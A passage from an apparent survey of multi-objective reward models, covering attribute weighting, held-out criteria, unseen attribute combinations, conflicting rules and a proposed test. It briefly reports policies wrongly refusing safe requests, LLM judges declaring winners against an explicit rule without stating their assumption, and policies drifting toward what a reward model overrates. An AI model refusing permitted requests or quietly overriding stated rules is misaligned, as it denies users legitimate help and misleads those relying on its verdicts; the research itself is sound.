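Here zᵢ is a reference value for attribute i. By this measure, with equal weights and reference values of zero, the coin flip still beats the balanced answer, because the worst of its two averages is 0.5. The rule did make training more stable than weighted sums, with which the policy often drifted to the edges of the front and sometimes collapsed. The fronts in all these studies plot averages over many prompts, so they can't show whether a policy in the middle writes balanced answers or alternates between extremes.

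### Conflicting attributes and longer lists

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, compared interpolation with direct training on helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. They trained policies at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, using MODPO, a method that trains on preference pairs for a chosen weighting without reinforcement learning. For weights halfway between these, they either merged the two neighbouring policies or used the nearest one. Neither method consistently matched a policy trained at the target weight, even though the nearest trained weight was only 0.1 away. Each policy had a single training run, so some of the mismatch may be chance.

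Other methods also struggle when attributes conflict. Combining predictions did worse than retraining when the attributes were harmlessness and humour. Rewards-in-Context beat the expert system at a few weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Li and colleagues attribute this to the extra round of training on new answers that Rewards-in-Context received.

Adding attributes also makes control harder. MOC scored a tau of 1.00 with two attributes, but averaged 0.66 with three (harmlessness, helpfulness and humour), where Rewards-in-Context averaged 0.33. The drop may be smaller than it looks because the measures differ. The three-attribute version compares each weight with its own reward. Helpfulness was the hardest to control, at 0.51.

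The five HelpSteer attributes show that a high average can go with a weak response to the weights. Li and colleagues compared equal weights with a weighting that raised complexity and verbosity from 0.2 to 0.33 each and lowered the other three to 0.11. The table averages their scores within each group:

| Method | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence: equal weights | Same, weights lowered | Complexity, verbosity: equal weights | Same, weights raised |
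|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged parameters | 70.7 | 69.9 | 39.6 | 42.4 |
| Combined predictions | 71.4 | 70.5 | 43.0 | 45.5 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 73.5 | 68.0 | 42.5 | 47.0 |
| Hierarchical experts | 73.4 | 72.7 | 45.2 | 46.3 |

The expert system has the best overall average under both weightings, and it still leads by about a point when the user's own weights apply. But when the weights on complexity and verbosity went up, its scores on those attributes rose by only about one point. Rewards-in-Context's scores rose by 4.5 points, with a large loss of correctness.

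Some pairs of attributes need no adjustable weight. Tsoi and Dönmez measured how often two attributes favour different answers in the same pair of answers. In the HelpSteer data, helpfulness and correctness conflicted on only 3% of pairs, and MODPO improved both at every weight. Helpfulness and a preference for short answers conflicted on 77%, and in the main setting no weight improved both.

This prediction failed on UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from GPT-4. Helpfulness ratings conflicted with those for honesty, instruction following and truthfulness on only 16% to 19% of pairs, yet the score on the other attribute fell at every weight. Much of the apparent conflict came from length and repetition. Some policies averaged about 970 words per answer, and more than 95% of their answers repeated a four-word sequence. Blocking repetition when the same policies generated text raised both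 scores by 0.10 to 0.15.

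## Judging new criteria and new combinations of attributes

A reward model in use has to score answers on criteria that were not in its training, and to score answers that mix good and bad qualities in unfamiliar ways. Changing the weights on the attributes it was trained on does not test either ability. The table gives four tests, roughly from easiest to hardest, for an example model trained on answers rated for correctness, warmth and brevity.

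| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| New criterion | The model learned to reward short sentences and now has to reward answers without technical terms. |
| New combination | Training included correct answers in warm and cold tones, but wrong answers only in a cold tone. The model has to score a wrong answer in a warm tone. |
| Conflicting criteria | The instructions put correctness ahead of brevity, and the model has to choose between a long correct answer and a short wrong one. |
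| Unlisted quality | An answer is correct, warm and brief but reveals a neighbour's medical history, and no attribute covers privacy. |

Most of the evidence on reward models concerns new criteria. The evidence on new combinations comes mainly from models that generate text. Only a few experiments cover conflicts or unlisted qualities.

### New criteria of a familiar kind

A reward model has to read a new criterion as text in order to apply it. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 such criteria, called principles, about an answer's content, structure, tone, logic and style, such as using an encouraging tone or avoiding jargon. They used 150 principles in training and held out the other 50, from the same five categories, for a benchmark called RABench.

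RewardAnything-8B is a reward model that reads a principle, a prompt and a list of answers, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks all the answers at once. Its developers trained it with GRPO, starting from Qwen3-8B, so here the reward model was itself the policy. Its reward depended 85% on matching a reference ranking and 15% on producing well-formed output. Swapping an excellent answer with a poor one lowered the reward more than swapping two similar answers.

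To produce the reference rankings, four language models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) scored and ranked answers that ten models had written while trying to follow the principle. An algorithm then looked for the longest ordering in which enough of the judges (three out of four, for instance) supported every pair. Nobody checked the training rankings, but two people checked each ranking for RABench, and the team kept only the 1,002 that both accepted, which contain 31,806 pairs of answers.

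| Model | Pairs ranked correctly on RABench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (the base model) | 71.3% |
| Three ordinary reward models | 63.0%, 64.8% and 71.4% |
| RewardAnything without principles in training or use | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything trained by imitation instead of GRPO | 62.3% |

An 8-billion-parameter model scored within a point of GPT-4.1 on principles it was not trained on, and it scored 14.5 points lower when the principles were removed. But the new principles closely resemble the old ones. The same people wrote both sets for the same five categories, and accuracy was similar across categories (81.1% to 84.2%). Holding out a whole category, such as tone, would have been a harder test.

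A model can also rank many of the pairs correctly without using the principle. One ordinary reward model, which had learned a single fixed standard of quality, scored as well as Qwen3-8B. Stronger language models probably write answers that are better in general and follow the principle more closely, so general quality predicts many of the rankings.

The labels are a bigger problem because the same four judges ranked both the training and test answers, so RewardAnything learned to imitate the panel that then graded it. GPT-4.1's 82.5% is its agreement with a consensus it helped form. Agreement among judges can be misleading. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels on all seven sets of graded criteria, although noise in those labels could produce the same pattern.

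*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, took its criteria from feedback that more than 7,000 annotators wrote on 40,821 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 extracted principles from the feedback, such as clarity or accuracy of information, and gave each a "yes" or "no" for whether the answer met it, with a supporting quotation. The team kept a principle only if the other annotators had raised something close to it, which cut 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000, with 1,414 distinct wordings.

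They then trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer yes or no, given a prompt, an answer and a principle. The reward is its confidence:

reward = log P("yes") − log P("no")

PrincipleBench, built to test this, contains 487 pairs of answers. For each pair, three annotators agreed that one answer met a given criterion and the other did not. The seven criteria include clarity, absence of repetition and replying in the right language.

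| Reward model | Correct on PrincipleBench |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's yes-or-no model | 91.6% |
| Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data | 89.5% |
| NVIDIA's version that reasons before answering | 83.8% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 73.5% |

PrincipleBench is better than RABench in having human labels, but worse in that the Bradley-Terry model scored 89.5% without being given a principle. In most pairs, then, the answer that met the criterion must also have been the better answer overall. The yes-or-no model's lead is about ten pairs out of 487. The criteria are also hardly new, since clarity, accuracy and relevance are the most common words in the training principles.

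RewardAnything's low score is partly due to stricter grading. A model that compares answers side by side gets credit only if it picks the right one in both orders, and RewardAnything is sensitive to order. On another benchmark, it was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second.

In the NVIDIA study's stronger result, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO against the reasoning version, using the principle attached to each prompt. Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, a test on difficult chat prompts, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training against the Bradley-Terry model. So telling a reward model what to look for can improve training even when the criteria are familiar.

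*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models that write answers, rather than score them, to follow written principles. It then tests them on held-out principles and on finance and medicine, two subjects absent from training. Their answers won up to 80.2% of comparisons in finance and 86.3% in medicine against a baseline that relies on in-context learning.

### Familiar qualities in new combinations

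The difficulty of a new combination depends on whether the qualities interact. Suppose people give a correct, warm answer 5 points, a correct, cold one 4 and a wrong, cold one 2. Warmth seems to be worth a point, so a weighted sum fitted to these three ratings would give a wrong, warm answer 3. But people might give it only 1, because a friendly tone makes the mistake more convincing. The size of the surprise is:

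interaction = rating(wrong, warm) − rating(wrong, cold) − rating(correct, warm) + rating(correct, cold)

Here the interaction is 1 − 2 − 5 + 4 = −2. A weighted sum scores the missing combination correctly, without having seen it, only if the interaction is zero, and the three familiar ratings don't show whether it is.

The first experiments to withhold combinations of attributes used models that generate text with requested attributes. In *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, Zhang, Glass and He (2022) trained GPT-2 to write news articles with a given topic and length, and reviews with a given sentiment and length. For one topic at a time, such as sports, they removed every mention of length from that topic's training commands. The training data then included requests for sports articles and requests for short texts, but none for short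 sports articles.

The table compares two methods by how often their text met both requirements. In the first, the model reads the command and writes the text. In the second, a classifier estimates at each step whether the unfinished text will match the command, and this estimate guides the choice of the next word.

| Method | News, all combinations seen | News, new combinations | Reviews, all combinations seen | Reviews, new combinations |
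|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the command | 61.2% | 59.3% | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| Classifier steers the model | 91.4% | 54.8% | 64.0% | 4.6% |

The classifier is the closest thing to a reward model in these experiments because it scores text against a written requirement, and it did far better than the other method except on new combinations. It still differs a lot from a reward model, since it was a small GPT-2 that had to judge unfinished text. The quality of the writing also collapsed along with the control, so the steering may have failed as much as the scoring.

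The same experiments also show that new criteria aren't always easier than new combinations. When Zhang and colleagues removed a whole topic from training, the model that takes commands as input wrote on that topic only 22% of the time, compared with 97% for topics it had seen. A new topic was much harder for it than a new combination of old ones. The training text of today's language models covers almost any criterion a developer might write, which is probably why new criteria now seem easier.

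*Seen to Unseen* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested new combinations of attributes in dialogue. The data had six emotions and four kinds of speech act, such as asking a question. The paper trained models on 18 of the 24 combinations and tested them on the other six. With a standard method that puts the attribute labels in front of the text, accuracy on the speech act fell from 43.2% on trained combinations to 33.5% on new ones, and accuracy on emotion fell from 71.3% to 67.3%. The paper's own method lost less than half a point on either attribute. Its training compares the real reply's probability under the right combination with its probability under made-up wrong combinations, which teaches the model to treat the attributes separately.

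How much accuracy a model loses on new combinations depends heavily on which combinations the researchers withhold from training. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests three schemes on four sets of reviews. The easiest withholds one combination at a time. Another withholds half of them, chosen so that the pairs of attributes in training and testing differ as much as possible. The hardest keeps for training only the fewest combinations that still include every attribute value. Each table cell gives the average accuracy on seen combinations, then on new ones.

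| Method | One withheld | Half withheld | Fewest in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes trained together (contrastive prefixes) | 83.8 / 80.4 | 81.2 / 69.8 | 79.9 / 57.6 |
| Attributes trained separately (Distribution Lens) | 84.8 / 55.6 | 85.5 / 49.5 | 87.8 / 51.5 |
| ChatGPT with five examples in its prompt | 56.6 / 49.2 | 57.1 / 49.8 | 56.6 / 49.5 |

The first method loses little when the test withholds one combination, but it loses 22 points under the hardest scheme. Zhong and colleagues found that choosing the withheld half at random often badly understates the loss, because the two halves end up alike. The separately trained parts in the second row lost the most, which is a concern for designs that train one reward model per attribute. Rehearsing new combinations during training improved nearly all the results, but by at most 3.64%.

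In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), the number of distinct combinations in an image generator's training data mattered more than the number of images. When training included 75% of the colour and shape combinations, the generators got both attributes right on every withheld combination. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), some combinations were consistently harder than others across most of the vision models tested, so an average over combinations can hide failures on particular ones.

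### Why these experiments test writers and not scorers

Published experiments that withhold combinations of attributes from a reward model are hard to find, partly because every withheld combination needs new human labels. A simple classifier can check whether a text is short and about sports, but a reward model has to pick the better of two answers, and only people can judge whether it picked correctly.

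The usual data also contain few of the combinations that would matter most, such as answers that are helpful but wrong. Failures are harder to notice in a reward model than in a model that generates text. When a model asked for a short sports article writes a long one, the error is easy to see, but a reward model that misjudges an answer still returns an ordinary-looking score.

Two recent studies come close to testing how reward models judge new combinations of qualities. One of them, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), trained a last layer on top of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets in turn, and tested the resulting reward models on UltraFeedback. Accuracy depended on large gaps between the scores of better and worse answers and on "connectivity", which is roughly how well the training comparisons cover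 the test comparisons. It tests reward models, but whole datasets differ in many ways besides their combinations of qualities, so it doesn't isolate the effect of new combinations.

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) describes experiments with a reward that gives separate credit for the parts of an output and for how they fit together. Training with reinforcement learning improved performance on new combinations of familiar instructions, such as jumping twice and then turning left. The reward came from comparing the output with a known correct answer, so any errors on new combinations came from the policy rather than the reward.

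The compositional preference models of Go and colleagues transferred well to larger reference models, but that test measured learning from little data.

### Conflicting criteria with a stated rule

RewardAnything's main evidence on conflicting criteria is a single case study. Yu and colleagues wrote one long principle, outside their original 200, which asked a policy to refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing safe ones, and decline gently while offering an alternative. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, using only RewardAnything for reward, and trained a second policy against an ordinary reward model. The RewardAnything policy wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests than the second policy or Qwen3-8B before this training. It still refused most unsafe requests and more often offered an alternative, and GPT-4.1 preferred its general writing.

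The result is encouraging, but the goals mostly don't conflict within one answer, because the first applies to harmful requests and the second to safe ones. With one principle and one policy, it's also impossible to tell whether the stated priorities caused the result. Testing reversed priorities would have shown this.

A smaller experiment in the same paper does vary the priorities. It used the hard part of RM-Bench, which pairs a short correct answer with a long, well-formatted wrong one. RewardAnything chose correctly 82.5% of the time when told to judge only accuracy, and 81.6% when told to consider length only if accuracy was equal. It did notably worse when told to weigh the two equally. An instruction that asked for accurate and detailed answers but gave no rule for conflicts could do worse than "Good responses are preferred."

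These figures show that a clear priority helps when it matches the labels. RM-Bench always counts the correct answer as better, so it can't test whether the model would follow the opposite priority.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, November 2026) directly tested whether language model judges follow an explicit rule. Under the rule, an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on something, the judge must say that the rule doesn't decide. The judges saw no text, only a list of which answer had won each of five criteria, so they could not misjudge the answers themselves.

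Six judges that did not reason before answering handled every clear case and every tie correctly, but on 1,345 conflicts they declared a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. In 577 cases, a judge chose the same answer again when the test was repeated with the two answers swapped. Each time, that answer had won more criteria, even though the instructions forbade counting criteria this way.

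Reasoning almost removed the problem. Three models that reasoned first broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgements. With real text to read, the errors came back in a different form. The team took 23 pairs of answers on which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, and showed each pair to four reasoning judges in both orders:

| Judge | Valid verdicts | Verdicts that declared a winner |
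|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 45 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 25 |

Every declared winner followed correctly from the judge's own scores. The scores were wrong, because the judges rated one answer at least as high as the other on every attribute in pairs where people saw a trade-off. Twenty-three pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that better rule-following won't by itself make a reward model judge conflicts between attributes correctly.

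A judge may apply its own rule when the developer does not state one. On 400 presentations of conflicts between simple answers, GPT-6.1-sol never declared a winner when it had the explicit rule. Without the rule, it declared a winner 176 times, and in 119 of those cases it did not mention the assumption behind its choice.

Pan and colleagues tested a rule for when to withhold judgement, which is simpler than a ranked list of priorities. GRPO could handle a withheld judgement by giving both answers the same reward, but developers usually want the conflict resolved. Resolving it requires a judge that can apply "correctness first" and "brevity first" to the same pair and reach opposite verdicts.

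### Qualities that no criterion describes

A weighted sum of listed attributes can't reliably account for a quality that isn't on the list. If two answers have the same score on every listed attribute, they get the same reward, even if one of them reveals a neighbour's medical history. Missing criteria also affected the policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with rubrics. To account for unlisted qualities, a reward model needs to make an overall judgement of its own or write new criteria for each case.

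Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the second option at DeepSeek in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. In a preliminary experiment, language models scored answers with no principles, with principles that each model wrote for itself, and with a selected set of principles. GPT-4o wrote the candidates for the selected set and scored the answers with them, and the team kept the principles whose scores agreed with the correct labels.

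| Judge and test | No principles | Its own principles | Selected principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hard chat pairs | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, instruction following | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B, hard chat pairs | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction following | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Selected principles raised accuracy every time. Self-written ones helped only once, when the weaker judge scored hard chat pairs. But the selection used the same correct labels as the test, so the last column is closer to an upper limit on accuracy than to what a usable method would achieve. The results show that GPT-4o can write useful principles, but not how a model would recognise them without knowing the answer.

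The DeepSeek team trained a reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, to address this problem. It writes principles for each prompt, criticises the answers using those principles, and scores them. In GRPO training, the model receives a reward of 1 if the best answer gets the highest score and −1 otherwise, so principles that lead to the right choice become more likely. After training, the team samples the model several times and adds up the scores, so the total reflects several sets of principles. The benchmark results are only indirect evidence on this problem, because none of the test pairs was chosen for having an important quality that was missing from a list of criteria.

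Even a long list of attributes may leave something out. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues at Meta, 2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes and also pick an overall winner. When two judges agreed on every attribute that both could judge consistently, with at least 20 such attributes, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Cao and colleagues explain this by the judges' different priorities, which their other results support, but a quality outside the 87 attributes would have the same effect.

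### A test that would settle the question

To test whether a reward model can judge new combinations of attributes, experimenters could withhold some combinations from its training data. Four attributes, say correctness, safety, brevity and warmth, each at three levels, make 81 combinations. Every level of every attribute has to appear in training, or the experimenters couldn't tell whether an error came from a new level or a new combination. They would withhold pairings of levels, such as low correctness with high warmth, each of which removes nine combinations. They should choose some pairings where they expect the attributes to interact and some where they don't.

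They would also train separate models on 25%, 50% and 75% of the combinations, using the same number of comparisons for each model. This would show whether coverage matters as much for reward models as it does for image generators. At least one split should follow Zhong and colleagues' scheme and make the training and test sets as different as possible.

Natural data won't supply the answers this test needs. In 78% of 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a large set of human comparisons that Pan and colleagues analysed, one answer was at least as good as the other on all four criteria and better on at least one. Conflicts between criteria are therefore a minority, and a model can do well on an ordinary benchmark while handling them badly. A language model could instead edit each answer to change one attribute at a time, with people checking that only that attribute changed. Edited text may carry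 traces that a reward model can pick up, so the test also needs some unedited answers with rare combinations of attributes.

The labels have to come from people, and the choice of people matters. On MultiPref, another set of human ratings, raters' overall choices contradicted their own attribute scores only 0.6% of the time when those scores pointed to a clear winner. When Pan and colleagues replaced each rater's scores with the average of three other raters' scores, the figure rose to 28.8%. Using a single other rater gave a similar result, so averaging isn't the cause. People may see different qualities in the same answer, or they may adjust their attribute scores to fit a choice they have already made. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by having one group rate only attributes, another make only overall choices, and a third do both. How often people agree with each other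 also sets a realistic ceiling for any reward model.

Each conflict should come with two opposite instructions, "correctness first" and "brevity first", and raters should confirm the right winner under each. A reward model that ignores the instruction picks the same answer both times and scores 50%. This fixes a flaw in PrincipleBench, where a model shown no principle still got nine pairs in ten right. To test the unlisted quality, the experimenters would leave one attribute, such as privacy, out of both the training labels and the criteria. They would then test the model on pairs that tie on everything else, judged by raters who see no list of criteria.

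The comparison models matter as much as the data:

| Comparison model | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The same reward model trained on all 81 combinations | How much accuracy the withheld combinations cost |
| A Bradley-Terry model trained on the same pairs | Whether scoring attributes separately helps at all |
| A weighted sum of the human attribute ratings | Whether the combination rule fails even with correct scores |
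| A large language model with the criteria in its prompt | Whether special training adds anything |
| A rule that prefers the shorter or the longer answer | Whether length alone explains the result |

The main result would be a gap, measured on the withheld combinations only:

gap = accuracy of the model trained on all combinations − accuracy of the model trained without them

Comparing accuracy on seen and unseen combinations would be simpler, but the unseen ones might just be harder. With 1,000 test pairs and accuracy near 80%, each accuracy estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the test can detect an overall gap of about five points. Reporting each combination separately would require several times as many pairs.

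Comparing the reward model with the weighted sum of human ratings would show where a failure comes from. If the weighted sum picks the right answer on withheld combinations and the reward model doesn't, the attribute scores are wrong. If both fail, the qualities interact, and no weighted sum would work. Cao and colleagues found a sign of the second possibility. With only 256 labels from each data source, refitting the attribute weights beat fine-tuning the judge on all four models they tried. With the full training data, fine-tuning won on three of the four, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. One explanation they suggest is that fine-tuning can learn judgements that fixed attribute scores and linear weights can't express.

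Besides measuring each reward model's accuracy on pairs, the experimenters should train a policy against it with GRPO, count how often the policy's answers fall into the withheld combinations, and have people rate those answers. Training pushes a policy toward whatever the reward model overrates, so a reward model that is wrong about only a few combinations could still produce a policy that often uses them.
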